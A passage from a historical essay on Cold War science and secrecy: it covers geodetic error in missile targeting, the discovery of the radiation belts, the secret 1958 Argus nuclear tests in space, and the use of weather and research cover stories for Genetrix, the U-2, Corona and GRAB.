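ARGON, a mapping camera that the United States flew in secret alongside its Corona reconnaissance satellites, took such photographs. Its pictures showed less detail than Corona's but covered wide areas with little distortion, so mapmakers could measure positions from them. Cloud dates the first successful mission to 1962, the year ANNA became public. The general framework had become open science, but the positions of particular places inside the Soviet Union, and the means of finding them, stayed secret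 until the government authorized declassification in 1995.

### How much geodesy mattered

Geodetic error was only one of the reasons a warhead might miss, and in the early years it was a small one. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

total error = √(guidance error² + geodetic error²)

Suppose a missile's guidance typically misses by one nautical mile, or 6,076 feet, a plausible figure for the first intercontinental missiles. Adding a geodetic error of 1,000 feet, the upper end of Macomber's range, raises the total error to 6,158 feet, an increase of about 1.3 percent. A warhead with about 4 percent more explosive yield would make up for this, because the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield. Against a city the difference would not matter, since a one-megaton explosion wrecks ordinary houses several miles away.

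Geodetic error matters more as guidance improves. If guidance misses by only 1,000 feet, the same geodetic error raises the total error to 1,414 feet, and the warhead needs 2.8 times the yield to do the same damage to a buried missile silo. This calculation also understates the problem, because a wrong datum shifts every missile fired from one base at one area in the same direction, whereas guidance errors vary from one missile to the next. A second shot at the silo would therefore tend to miss on the same side as the first.

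Brown's testimony to the subcommittee about existing missiles fits these figures. He had an interest in saying so, because he was defending the decision to open ANNA. By then, captured surveys, years of gravity measurements and the first satellites had already improved the available data. Representative Bob Casey of Texas asked him about a different kind of missile, with limited power and high accuracy, which would need better data than the country had. Brown replied that the Pentagon had considered this carefully, but that he could not say more in open session.

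## The radiation belts and the secret Argus nuclear tests

In August and September 1958, during the IGY, the US Navy exploded three nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic to create an artificial radiation belt around the Earth. An IGY satellite measured the belt, but the United States did not tell its IGY partners about the tests. The plan for the tests, code-named Argus, already existed when James Van Allen's group at the State University of Iowa used the first American satellites to discover the natural radiation belts that spring.

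### Normal, high and zero

Van Allen wanted to count cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from deep space, before they hit the atmosphere. His graduate student George Ludwig built the instrument around a Geiger counter, a gas-filled tube in which each passing particle sets off a brief electrical discharge. Ludwig had designed it for Vanguard and moved it to the Army's rocket after Sputnik. In *The First Explorer Satellites*, Ludwig (2004) recalls that the team planned for the first satellite only to transmit its count and for the second to carry a tape recorder as well.

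Explorer 1's rocket produced more thrust than expected, so the satellite climbed to 1,592 miles instead of about 1,000. Ground stations received only fragments of its signal, and the readings were inconsistent. Sometimes the counter registered about as many particles as expected from cosmic rays, and sometimes far more. Over several South American stations, it registered none.

Explorer 2, the first satellite with a recorder, fell into the Atlantic on 5 March 1958, apparently because its last stage did not ignite. Explorer 3 reached orbit three weeks later. When Ludwig visited Iowa City at the end of March, Explorer 3's recordings had not yet arrived and nobody could explain the zeros. A few days later the group read the first tapes and could follow the count around a whole orbit as it rose steeply, dropped to zero and came back.

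As Carl McIlwain realized, the counter read zero because there was too much radiation, not too little. After each discharge, a Geiger tube needs a moment to recover before it can produce another full pulse, and a particle that arrives too early starts the wait again. If *n* particles arrive each second and the recovery time is τ, the count is approximately:

count per second = n × e^(−nτ)

If the tube needs a ten-thousandth of a second to recover, it counts about 905 particles a second when 1,000 arrive, about 5 when 100,000 arrive, and practically none when a million arrive. When McIlwain tested a prototype of the tube with X-rays, it stopped counting, and his colleague Ernest Ray left a note on Van Allen's door that read "SPACE IS RADIOACTIVE".

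The group concluded that parts of the orbit held at least a thousand times as many particles as cosmic rays could account for. Van Allen announced the discovery on 1 May 1958 at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union.

### How a magnetic field traps a particle

A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways, at right angles to both its path and the field, so the particle turns in a circle. The radius is:

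r = p ÷ (qB)

Here p is the particle's momentum, q its charge and B the strength of the field. An electron with an energy of one million electron volts, typical of electrons from nuclear fission, circles with a radius of about 100 meters in the field above New York. The field does not affect motion along its own direction, so a particle that is also moving north or south spirals around a field line.

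These lines arch high over the equator and come down near the magnetic poles, where they crowd together and the field is stronger. As the electron spirals into the stronger field, more of its speed goes into circling and less into moving forward. When it has no forward speed left, it turns around and spirals toward the other hemisphere. The place where it turns depends on α, the angle between its path and the field line as it crosses the equator:

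field at the turning point = field at the equator ÷ sin² α

An electron that crosses the equator at 30 degrees to the magnetic field line turns back where the field is four times as strong. If the angle is very small, the turning point lies inside the atmosphere, and the electron collides with air and is lost. Some of the energy from these collisions becomes light, which is how auroras form. If the turning point lies above the atmosphere, the electron travels back and forth between the hemispheres, making each round trip in a fraction of a second.

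The electron also drifts around the Earth. The magnetic field weakens with height, so the electron's path curves less on the outer side of each turn than on the inner side, and each turn ends slightly east of where it began. (Protons, which have the opposite charge, drift west.) *Operation ARGUS 1958* (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), the Pentagon's official history of the tests, explains that electrons released at one point can spread in this way into a shell around the planet within a few hours.

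Earth's magnetic field keeps the particles trapped, but how they got there needed a separate explanation. Cosmic rays have too much momentum for the field to capture. In July 1958 Sergei Vernov, who had narrowly missed discovering the belts with Sputnik 2, and his colleague Alexander Lebedinsky proposed that cosmic rays knock neutrons out of the atmosphere. A neutron has no charge, so it can fly up through the field freely. If it decays there into a proton and an electron, the field captures both. S. Fred Singer, the early promoter of research satellites, published a similar idea two weeks later. The mechanism explains the inner belt, which consists mainly of energetic protons. Sputnik 3 found signs of a separate outer zone, made up mostly of electrons, whose number rises and falls with bursts of charged particles from the Sun.

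### The elevator engineer's idea

Nicholas Christofilos had thought about trapped electrons before anyone knew that they occurred in nature. He was born in Boston and grew up in Greece, where he worked for an elevator maintenance company and studied physics in his spare time. According to Derouin (2018) in *Operation Argus creates first anthropogenic space weather*, he independently worked out how to focus a particle beam with strong magnets, but the physicists at Berkeley who received his paper passed it around without understanding it. After a group at Brookhaven National Laboratory published the same principle, he went there to defend his claim and got a job. By 1957 he was at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California.

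That fall he proposed exploding a nuclear weapon several hundred miles up. The fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms give off fast electrons as they decay. Near the ground, these electrons stop within a few meters of air. Far above the atmosphere, they would escape, and the Earth's magnetic field would trap them.

Jones and colleagues list three effects that interested the Defense Department. An explosion of several megatons might seriously disrupt radio and radar between 50 and 200 megahertz. Radiation in the shell might damage the mechanism that arms and detonates the warhead of an ICBM passing through it. The radiation might also endanger the crews of future spacecraft. Planners could imagine using the shell as a shield against missiles, or to blind an enemy's radar before an attack.

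The idea for the Argus tests came before the discovery of the natural belts, although later accounts sometimes say that the discovery inspired them. The idea reached the president's science advisers on 3 January 1958, four weeks before Explorer 1 was launched. In February about twenty physicists spent two weeks at Livermore studying it. On 6 March, the day after Explorer 2 fell into the sea, James Killian and the physicist Herbert York described the plan to Eisenhower, who approved a test and ordered a satellite to measure its effects. Van Allen's group could not yet explain the zero readings in its data. Eisenhower gave final approval on 1 May, the day Van Allen announced the discovery.

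### A deadline in September

The Livermore group had hoped that Teak, an explosion already planned for the Pacific that summer, might test the theory. They concluded that it would show only limited effects and recommended a separate test as soon as possible. The planners set a deadline of 1 September because officials expected a moratorium on nuclear testing to begin in the fall. Rear Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who commanded the operation, wrote that the political climate "rendered the future of nuclear testing politically uncertain". The planners had about five months to prepare, whereas an American nuclear test series normally took a year or more.

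The only rocket available before the deadline was the X-17a, an unguided three-stage missile that could not climb very high. Near the equator, it could not have reached the field lines the physicists wanted, but farther from the equator those lines come down within its range. The field also dips unusually close to the Earth near Brazil, where trapped electrons would run into the atmosphere. If the explosion took place just east of this dip, the electrons would drift most of the way around the world before reaching it. The planners therefore chose the far South Atlantic, which was also outside the normal shipping lanes. The field lines from there came down again near the Azores, where the United States had an air base.

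The launching ship was the USS *Norton Sound*, from which Van Allen had fired Aerobee sounding rockets in 1949 and 1950. Its crew tested the X-17a four times off California in July, and two of the flights failed. One rocket broke up within three seconds, and its dummy warhead container landed about 300 feet from the ship. The engineers changed the design and had time for only one more trial, which succeeded. On 1 August the *Norton Sound* sailed with three rockets, the last loaded two and a half hours earlier.

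### Explorer 4's two purposes

The Army launched Explorer 4 on 26 July 1958. Scientists in other countries saw it as the next American IGY satellite, and it did serve the IGY. In January 1956 Van Allen had proposed a satellite to study auroral particles, but it needed a more steeply inclined orbit than Vanguard's. Ludwig writes that Explorer 4 met some of the proposal's aims. It also carried detectors from Iowa into the belts that Explorers 1 and 3 had found.

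The nuclear tests set Explorer 4's schedule. The satellite had to measure the natural radiation first, so that physicists could subtract it later, and then be in the right orbit when the weapons exploded. Its main objective, according to Jones and colleagues, was to pass through the artificial belt and measure how many electrons Earth's magnetic field held, how long they stayed and how fast they drifted. A companion, Explorer 5, failed to reach orbit in August. The Navy also tried and failed six times to launch tiny satellites from a fighter aircraft.

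More than forty ground stations followed Explorer 4 or recorded its signals. They included the Minitrack radio network and the Smithsonian's tracking cameras, both set up for the IGY. The camera stations had civilian operators to avoid suspicion of a military purpose, but they helped calculate the orbit of a satellite that was monitoring a secret weapons experiment. The countries hosting the stations presumably did not know what the satellite was monitoring.

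Van Allen was in an awkward position. On 31 July the IGY's organizers opened their last meeting, in Moscow, and the United States exploded Teak in the Pacific while Explorer 4 monitored it. Van Allen stayed at home and sent Ray to Moscow to report the findings of Explorers 1 and 3. He told Walsh in 2000 that he had been "up to my ears in work on Explorer 4 and 5" and on Argus. He also described a "haze of ambiguity" about which parts of his work were classified.

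### Three shots in the South Atlantic

Nine ships and about 4,500 men took part, and most of the men did not know why. The Atlantic ships had written orders to evaluate new equipment in a range of climates. The *Norton Sound*, based in California, was supposedly going to fire missiles in a remote part of the Pacific. The seaplane tender *Albemarle*, bound for the Azores, was on a shakedown cruise and helping the Air Force with communications tests. Some captains received the real orders only at sea. When the ships met on 23 August, the *Norton Sound* signaled the admiral, "Doctor Livingstone, I presume?"

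Derouin puts each weapon's yield at 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The heights and durations in the table also come from Derouin. The count of rockets that the Air Force fired from Virginia, Florida and Puerto Rico to sample the electrons comes from Jones and colleagues.

| Shot | Date in 1958 | Height | Sampling rockets launched | How long the shell lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
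| Argus 1 | 27 August | 200 km | 4 | About three weeks |
| Argus 2 | 30 August | 240 km | 12 | About three weeks |
| Argus 3 | 6 September | 540 km | None | About a month |

The heights of the three Argus explosions are uncertain. The official history, published in 1982, puts them all between 125 and 300 miles (200 to 480 kilometers), and the government had still not released the exact figures by then.

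The first shot lit the clouds from horizon to horizon. A pilot flying above them saw "a great luminous ball", and his crew photographed colored auroras for half an hour. Another aurora appeared near the Azores, on the far side of the equator, where electrons traveling along the same field lines struck the air. After this shot the planners moved the ships farther south to bring the northern end of the field lines closer to the instruments. Bad weather and trouble with the last rocket delayed the third shot until five days after the deadline.

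Explorer 4 crossed a thin new shell of electrons after each explosion. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Operation Argus*, the measurements traced the shell to heights of more than 4,000 miles. Christofilos had been right that the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons from a bomb.

### Whether it worked as a weapon

The Pentagon's historians conclude that Argus confirmed the theory, and they report that the shell weakened radar signals. The tests showed that a shell would form, but nobody sent a warhead through one, so they did not show that it would stop a missile. Derouin writes that officials judged the shells too short-lived for military use. Magnetic storms had probably shortened the lives of the first two, so a defender could not have counted on a shell lasting a fixed time.

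Teak had a much clearer military effect, knocking out most long-distance shortwave radio across a wide area of the Pacific. The debris it threw into the ionosphere, rather than trapped electrons, stopped that layer from reflecting radio waves.

The Argus weapons were tiny compared with the several megatons that Christofilos's defensive scheme required. In July 1962 the United States came closer to that scale with Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 kilometers above Johnston Island. That fall the Soviet Union exploded three more weapons just outside the atmosphere. Baker and Panasyuk write that electrons from these tests stayed in Earth's magnetic field for years and that the radiation disabled at least a dozen scientific satellites by early 1963. Christofilos had predicted this kind of damage, but he had meant it for warheads. A warhead would cross the belt once, in minutes,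 whereas a satellite passes through it repeatedly and accumulates a dose. To stop warheads, the belt would have needed to be far more intense, and it would also have ruined the defender's own satellites.

### What the secrecy kept from other scientists

According to Jones and colleagues, the planners insisted on secrecy because the explosions would disturb the upper atmosphere around the world, and any country with suitable instruments could record the effects. The United States could not hide the disturbances, but it could keep other countries from learning when to look or what they were seeing.

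Keeping Argus secret went against the IGY's central idea, that scientists in many countries should prepare for the same events and observe them together. Hundreds of foreign stations were recording auroras, the magnetic field and the ionosphere that August. By the time the public learned of Argus, the electrons had been gone for months. Station operators could search their routine records once the government released the dates, but it was too late to point a camera or start a faster recording. Sputnik 3 was also in orbit with Vernov's radiation counters, and with a warning his group could have looked for the shells too.

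The secrecy also meant that a foreign physicist studying the belts in September 1958 would not have known that some of the electrons came from bombs. Only a small group of Americans knew about the tests, including the National Security Council, the president's science advisers and the people running the experiment. The chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the plan on 3 July.

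Secrecy also affected safety. Mustin reported that security prevented the usual radiation-protection program. The Navy declared no danger zone, because a warning to shipping would have revealed the site. Instead, aircraft searched the sea within 300 nautical miles of the *Norton Sound*, but they landed nine hours before the firing. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and of the 264 film badges issued, none worn by a person showed a meaningful dose. But the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA, 2021), the Pentagon agency that now keeps the history of the tests, reports that the badges and many other records of the operation are lost.

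In *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)*, Wellerstein (2012) objects to the loss of data and also finds it alarming that a few people with security clearances approved an experiment on the whole planet, given that physicists had badly misjudged nuclear explosions before. Their predictions for Argus held, and the low yields limited the damage an error could have done. The objection is still reasonable because outsiders could not check the calculations beforehand.

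Even so, physicists could learn things from Argus that they could not learn from the natural belts, because they knew when and where the electrons had entered the Earth's magnetic field and roughly what energies they had. They could watch the shell of electrons spread and fade, whereas in a natural belt new particles constantly replace those that escape. The electrons also traced the shape of the field far above the Earth. If the United States had wanted only these results, it could have announced the shots and invited everyone to measure them. But that would have shown the Soviet Union how well the weapon worked, and the United States would have had to defend nuclear explosions in space just as governments were moving toward a moratorium.

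### Van Allen and the *New York Times*

Van Allen thought the secrecy had stopped being useful. On 21 February 1959 he wrote to Killian to argue for a prompt and full report. Scientists without clearances were already discussing the idea, he said, and the Soviet Union could do the same experiment and take the credit. The United States would then be "Sputniked" again. He told Killian that the tests "undoubtedly constitute the greatest geophysical experiment ever conducted by man". His case rested on prestige and the futility of secrecy, and the passages Wellerstein quotes do not mention any obligation to the IGY. This may only show what he thought would persuade the White House. (Derouin has him writing to Eisenhower, but the archival copy is addressed to Killian.)

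The Defense Department was already working on a release when the *New York Times* called to say it was about to publish. The newspaper claimed to have known about Argus well before the tests, so it had apparently held the story for more than six months. The administration officially announced the tests on 19 March, eleven weeks after the IGY ended, and released as much information as it could. The *Times* called Argus the "Greatest Scientific Experiment Ever Conducted", which is close to Van Allen's phrase, and *Life* ran an article headed "Triumph in Space for a 'Crazy Greek'".

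"Scientific experiment" was a fair description of the measurements and many of the results, but a poor one of why the government had paid for them. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation ARGUS* (1982), a one-page fact sheet, begins with the military reasons, which concerned radar, radio, warheads and spacecraft crews. It mentions the "pure scientific material of great value" that the operation also produced only at the end.

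### The question in Moscow

The release came in time for Van Allen's seminar at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in the summer of 1959. His interpreter, Yuri Galperin, recalled that the organizers cleared the Academy's main hall of everything except a central table with one chair for each person, and matched the number of Soviet participants to the number of Americans.

Van Allen remembered some of the questions as "real killers". One person asked how he knew that the radiation he had discovered had not come from an American nuclear test. Some American scientists had wondered whether it came from Soviet explosions. Van Allen answered with the Argus data. The electrons from the bombs had a quite different range of energies from the natural particles, so they were easy to tell apart. The artificial shells had also faded within weeks, while the natural belts remained. If Argus had still been secret,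 he could not have given his hosts this evidence.

In a letter to Van Allen in December 2000, Galperin wrote that the Soviet scientists had been impressed by "the generosity of the American side" in sharing its data. The scientists received the data almost a year after the explosions and four months after the *New York Times* had forced the announcement.

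## NASA, ARPA and reconnaissance behind scientific labels

On 29 July 1958, Eisenhower signed a law that divided American space work between the Defense Department and a new civilian agency, NASA. Three days earlier, the Army had launched Explorer 4 for both the IGY and the Argus tests. Before the law, the separation of scientific from military satellites had depended on informal understandings, such as the one Vanguard's sponsors reached over dinner in 1956. The law made openness the rule for civilian work, but it did not stop the government from passing off intelligence programs as science. The government had already done this with balloons and aircraft and would soon do it with satellites.

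### Who should run space

The Defense Department acted first, creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, a week after the launch of Explorer 1. ARPA took over space projects that the Army, Navy and Air Force had been competing for, and for several months it supervised both scientific and military satellites. Eisenhower approved a secret reconnaissance satellite, which became Corona, on the day ARPA was created, according to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007).

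Eisenhower at first leaned toward leaving all space work with the Pentagon, to avoid duplication. Vice President Richard Nixon thought a civilian agency would make a better impression abroad, and James Killian, the president's science adviser, also favored one. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government aircraft research body, was the obvious candidate but was too small for the job. On 5 March Eisenhower ordered his budget office to draft a bill for a new agency built around it. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, heavily influenced the final text, and Congress added a council under the president to coordinate civilian and military work.

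On 26 March 1958, Eisenhower released *Introduction to Outer Space*, a pamphlet by Killian's committee, the President's Science Advisory Committee. It gave curiosity, defense, prestige and scientific knowledge as reasons for going into space, and suggested that the IGY might be a model for international exploration. It acknowledged that "a purely military enterprise" had made space exploration possible. The committee argued that research need not be too expensive because the military already had the rockets or was developing them. The civilian program's planners therefore expected from the beginning to use missiles as launchers.

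### What the Space Act required

The National Aeronautics and Space Act declared that American activities in space "should be devoted to peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". It put a civilian agency in charge of them, except for those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense, which it left to the Defense Department. The president would settle doubtful cases.

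This test depended on a satellite's purpose, not its equipment. A camera could belong to NASA if it photographed clouds for weather forecasters, but belonged to the Pentagon if it photographed airfields. The declaration about peaceful purposes covered both agencies, so it made sense only if defense counted as peaceful, a position American officials also took at the United Nations.

For scientists, the clauses on publication made disclosure the default at NASA, whereas military reviewers had cleared every public statement under Vanguard. NASA had to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of its activities and results, and to open its information to public inspection. It could withhold only information that was classified for national security or that another law required or allowed it to withhold, and it could not keep either kind from the responsible committees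 of Congress.

Other clauses show how close the new agency remained to the military. NASA's administrator could set security rules, and anyone who broke them faced up to a year in prison. NASA counted as a defense agency under the law on secret patents, so it could ask the government to keep an invention secret. The Act also made it an aim of the program that NASA pass discoveries of military value to the defense agencies, and that they pass useful discoveries back. NASA would be expected to point out the military uses of a result from one of its satellites even if a physicist had published it.

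### What moved and what stayed

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 and absorbed NACA. For four years the president could transfer related work to it from other agencies, but after 1958 Congress had sixty days to block each transfer. Vanguard and about 150 Naval Research Laboratory staff moved to NASA at once, and NASA also took over ARPA's scientific satellites and Moon probes. The Army gave up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that December but kept von Braun's rocket group until 1960. According to The Space Review, the White House also ordered ARPA to hand over its weather satellite, which became Tiros. The Pentagon kept the satellites for reconnaissance, missile warning and navigation.

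The two programs still shared a great deal. NASA launched many of its satellites on Air Force missiles from the Air Force range in Florida, and the Act allowed the services to give NASA rockets and lend it officers. Most of NASA's space scientists had come from military projects. The Act also set up a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee to keep each side "fully and currently informed", but Homer Newell, one of those scientists, writes on American Spacecraft that it was too remote from daily work to be much use. The scientists relied on old friendships instead, and in 1959 they formed a joint panel that met regularly and exchanged lists of projects.

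The panel argued early on about whether the armed services should do space science at all. Many people at NASA thought the services should come to them for it. The services replied that they could not apply science well unless they also practiced it. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, agreed with the services. So did Newell, which annoyed some of his colleagues. The services kept their own research satellites, and the Navy soon found them useful as cover.

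Disputes about secrecy were more serious. Some officials worried that even Tiros's weather pictures, which showed nothing smaller than 400 to 800 meters across, might provoke foreign protests and endanger reconnaissance. During the quarrel over geodetic data, Dryden asked the National Academy what the United States had promised to publish under the IGY. The documents he received showed a general understanding that the country would publish satellite data usable for geodesy, including the exact positions of its tracking stations. NASA and the Pentagon eventually agreed that NASA would publish its own geodetic results and the Pentagon alone would decide what to do with the rest of the data.

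After several failures and delays, some NASA officials proposed classifying launch dates to protect the country's reputation. Newell objected in March 1960 that university researchers had no security clearances, and that anyone who knew of a planned flight to a planet could work out roughly when it had to leave. He also warned that countries such as India and Japan, which opposed classified work on their soil, would not welcome the Smithsonian's tracking cameras. NASA decided to give participants the dates they needed and ask them to be discreet.

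### Cover as a separate device

Even when a program is classified, outsiders may notice its launch site or aircraft and wonder what it is for. A cover story gives them a harmless explanation. Four American intelligence programs of the period used science as cover.

| Program | Public purpose | Secret purpose | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetrix balloons, early 1956 | Weather research | Photographing the Soviet bloc and China | Soviet officials displayed captured balloons in February 1956 |
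| U-2 aircraft, from 1956 | Research on weather and cosmic rays | Photographing the Soviet Union and other countries | Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960 and captured the pilot |
| Discoverer satellites, from 1959 | Engineering tests and biology | Corona, which returned photographs on film | The United States acknowledged Corona in 1995 |
| SolRad satellite, June 1960 | Measuring the Sun's radiation | GRAB, which intercepted Soviet radar signals | The United States acknowledged GRAB in 1998 |

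### Genetrix and the IGY's name

The Air Force planned to release camera balloons in Europe and let the wind carry them across the Soviet Union. The State Department's top-secret *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* of November 1955 described a plan for about 2,700 balloons, 200 of which would intercept electronic signals instead of taking photographs. Air attachés were to brief ambassadors on a cover story that they could give to local officials and reporters once Washington allowed it.

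The government appears to have linked this cover story to the IGY. The CIA's internal history of the U-2 (1992) states that the Air Force presented the balloons as weather research connected with the IGY. According to a history by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that later ran American spy satellites, the cover story described a worldwide survey "in conjunction with the International Geophysical Year", as quoted in The Intercept's *U.S. Sent “Weather” Balloons to Spy on China and the Soviet Union* (2023). CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air* reports that the Air Force and the State Department also promised to share the data with everyone, including the Soviet Union.

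These are all later accounts, and the two agency histories paraphrase the cover story without reproducing the original announcement. The government officially claimed a link between Genetrix and the IGY, but the accounts give no sign that CSAGI or the American IGY committee had accepted Genetrix as part of the program, which would not begin for almost another eighteen months.

According to StratoCat, a website on the history of ballooning, the Air Force presented Genetrix as a continuation of Moby Dick, a series of balloon flights over the United States that newspapers had covered widely. But Moby Dick had itself been a test for reconnaissance. The U.S. State Department counts more than 500 Moby Dick balloons by mid-1954.

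Eisenhower approved Genetrix on 27 December 1955, and launches began two weeks later. The Air Force launched 516 balloons and eventually recovered the equipment from 46, of which only 34 had taken useful photographs. One set of photographs showed a large nuclear complex at Dodonovo in Siberia. Western radars also tracked the balloons, producing the best record yet of high-altitude winds over the Soviet bloc. These data had real meteorological value, although the CIA history mentions only their use in planning U-2 routes.

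The cover lasted less than a month. Soviet officials collected fallen balloons, cameras and transmitters and showed them to the world's press in Moscow. The British Movietone News newsreel *Weather Balloon Protest* (1956) reported both the American claim that the equipment was only for meteorology and the Soviet reply that its cameras could film the ground. On 7 February Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Moscow that the United States would release no more "weather research" balloons, but he did not apologize. According to Atlas Obscura, Soviet engineers used film from the captured cameras in Luna 3, which took the first pictures of the far side of the Moon in 1959.

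It is hard to measure how much Genetrix harmed the IGY, because the Soviet Union stayed in the program and its scientists already had other reasons to be guarded. The Air Force had used the IGY's name for a spying operation, but all the reputational risk fell on the meteorologists, who would soon be asking other countries to let them launch real weather balloons and to share the readings.

### The U-2 and NASA's false statement

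Richard Bissell of the CIA began preparing a cover story for the U-2 that same February, while protests over the balloons continued, and he too chose weather research. The plane's long wings and odd landing gear were sure to attract attention at foreign airfields. NACA agreed to act as the public sponsor, with the approval of Dryden, then its head. The first group of CIA pilots went abroad as the "1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional". On 7 May 1956 NACA announced that the Air Force's weather service would fly a new Lockheed plane to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at heights of up to 55,000 feet, although the U-2 could reach 72,000.

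Killian and Edwin Land, who had backed the U-2 from the start, proposed a different plan in case one was lost over hostile territory. They told Bissell in June 1956 that the United States should admit to the flights and explain that it was guarding against surprise attack. Bissell put the suggestion aside. The CIA decided to keep to the weather story even if a pilot was captured, though a live prisoner could contradict it.

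On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. The United States announced that a NASA weather flight had strayed off course, according to WNYC's *Chinese balloons conjure past confrontations over electronic eyes in the sky*. Reade (2011), in *U-2 Spy Planes*, writes that Dryden, by then at NASA, repeated the claims of 1956. NASA also showed reporters a U-2 with fake NASA markings, according to Dreamland Resort, a hobby site. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, the camera and the film.

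Some U-2s did carry out research, although NASA's account of Powers's flight was false. An Air Force laboratory used them to photograph lightning in violent storms, to collect tiny meteorites for an observatory in New York State in 1961, and to check cloud-top heights for the Weather Bureau's new radars between 1962 and 1967. Most of this work came after the cover had failed.

For scientists this was the most damaging of the four cases. The Air Force had told the cover story for Genetrix, but this time NASA, a civilian research agency less than two years old and legally required to publish its work, issued a lie under its own name. Only two months earlier, Newell had warned that even secrecy about launch dates could make NASA's partners unwelcome in India and Japan. Foreign officials now had reason to wonder what else NASA's weather research might include, only a month after the agency launched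 the first Tiros weather satellite.

### Corona as Discoverer

By 1958 reporters were writing about the Air Force's plans for a reconnaissance satellite. In response, the administration secretly restarted one part of the program as Corona, a satellite that would drop its film back to Earth in a capsule. According to Richelson's *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* (2003), the CIA supplied the camera and handled contracts and security, while the Air Force provided the rockets and ran the launches and recoveries. Bissell was in charge. The Space Act assigned military space work to the Defense Department and did not mention the CIA, so the most important American military satellite did not fit clearly into the Act's division between civilian and military work.

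The public saw a series of satellites called Discoverer, sponsored by ARPA. According to *Ike and his Spies in the Sky* (Haight 2009), an archivist's account based on the Eisenhower Library's records, the Pentagon's guidance for answering questions was that the first launches would test the vehicle and later ones would carry live animals to help the man-in-space program that ARPA and NASA were conducting together. Biology was a good cover because animals, like film, had to be brought back to Earth. This gave the Air Force an innocent reason to send planes over the Pacific to catch a capsule on its parachute.

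Officials also prepared answers for reporters, including "No" to the question "Is the Discoverer a reconnaissance satellite?" This denial went further than the White House's 1955 announcement of the IGY satellite, which had misled only by omission.

The Discoverer program did little biology. Discoverer 3 carried four mice in June 1959 but failed to reach orbit. The engineering work was real and difficult, since nobody had ever recovered an object from orbit. By 1 May 1960 eleven launches had failed, eight of them with cameras aboard. On 15 August Eisenhower posed with an American flag from the capsule of Discoverer 13, the first to be recovered. Discoverer 14 went up three days later with a camera, and its single capsule held more pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together.

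Corona's cover did not hide for long from Soviet leaders that the United States was spying from orbit, though it may well have hidden which satellites had cameras and how well they worked. Sislin and Caddell quote Khrushchev at the Paris summit in May 1960, offering to let American satellites "take as many pictures as they want". In July 1963 he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that he assumed the United States was photographing his country. Haight credits the cover with hiding Corona from the public and from Soviet scrutiny until 1995, which overstates how well it worked on Soviet leaders.

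Some insiders thought the secrecy was a mistake. Richard Leghorn, whose company built Corona's camera, argued in April 1959 that it presented satellites to other countries in the "worst possible" light, as espionage, and he wanted a political campaign to win acceptance for them. An intelligence estimate of August 1960, however, concluded that a public admission would force Moscow to react. That argument prevailed, and the government did not admit that it had reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

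The Kennedy administration soon found that blanket secrecy was simpler than cover stories. The Air Force had spoken openly about Samos, its other reconnaissance satellite, but by early 1961 its spokesman would say only that the flights tested components for "an observation capability", which Time's *All-Seeing Satellite* called "a masterpiece of Pentagonese". In March 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of every military space program, so that a secret launch would no longer point to a spy satellite. The Air Force stopped using the Discoverer name that year and no longer had to present its capsules as carriers for mice.

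Scientists did eventually use Corona's images. The USGS's *The U.S. Geological Survey, the U.S. Department of Defense* describes how federal civilian agencies used them under security restrictions in the 1960s and 1970s. In February 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered the release of the whole collection, partly for environmental research.

### GRAB and a real solar observatory

GRAB was the only one of the four programs to fly alongside a substantial scientific experiment. The Naval Research Laboratory built both payloads and launched the satellite on 22 June 1960. The public experiment, SolRad, measured the Sun's X-rays and ultraviolet light, while the secret payload picked up pulses from Soviet radars and relayed them to ground stations. GRAB's full name, "Galactic Radiation and Background", also sounded like astronomy.

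SolRad made the kind of solar observations that URSI had asked for in 1954. Herbert Friedman's group at the laboratory used it to confirm that bursts of solar X-rays cause sudden fadeouts of shortwave radio, and published the results. The public account of the satellite was accurate but incomplete.

Eisenhower was cautious about GRAB even though it had good cover. Powers had been shot down seven weeks before the launch, and the president insisted on approving each use of the receiver over Soviet territory himself, as he had with each U-2 flight. The Navy kept the receiver secret for 38 years. By then the solar measurements had long been in the scientific literature, and nobody had reason to doubt them. The risk fell on the solar physicists, whose satellite might have caused another U-2 affair if a Soviet listener had recognized the radar pulses it relayed.

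### Whether the split protected science

The government used scientific cover stories for Genetrix and the U-2 before the Space Act, and the Pentagon could have run Discoverer and GRAB without NASA. But NASA made some cover stories more believable, because the government could attach them to an agency with a good reputation and a real research program. The U-2 affair shows how readily officials would do this, and nothing in the Act prevented it.

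Still, the split did more for open science than for secret work. Most researchers on NASA's satellites never had to deal with classification, and they could tell foreign colleagues what they were flying and when. The exceptions were in subjects such as geodesy, where the measurements had military value no matter which agency made them. The split also made the blanket secrecy of 1962 possible. If scientific satellites had still belonged to the armed services, classifying every military launch would have made them secret too. Because NASA handled most of the science in public, the Pentagon could refuse to explain its satellites and had less need to invent experiments for them.

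The Soviet Union did not divide its space program in this way. Korolev's bureau designed missiles, scientific satellites and the first Soviet reconnaissance satellite, Zenit, which shared much of its design with the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit. The Academy of Sciences continued to speak for a program it did not control. From 1962 the Soviet government gave scientific and spy satellites the same name, Kosmos, and announced them in nearly the same words, as research on outer space. Foreign physicists could not tell from these announcements whether a new satellite would produce any data they could request.

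## COSPAR and space cooperation after the Year ended

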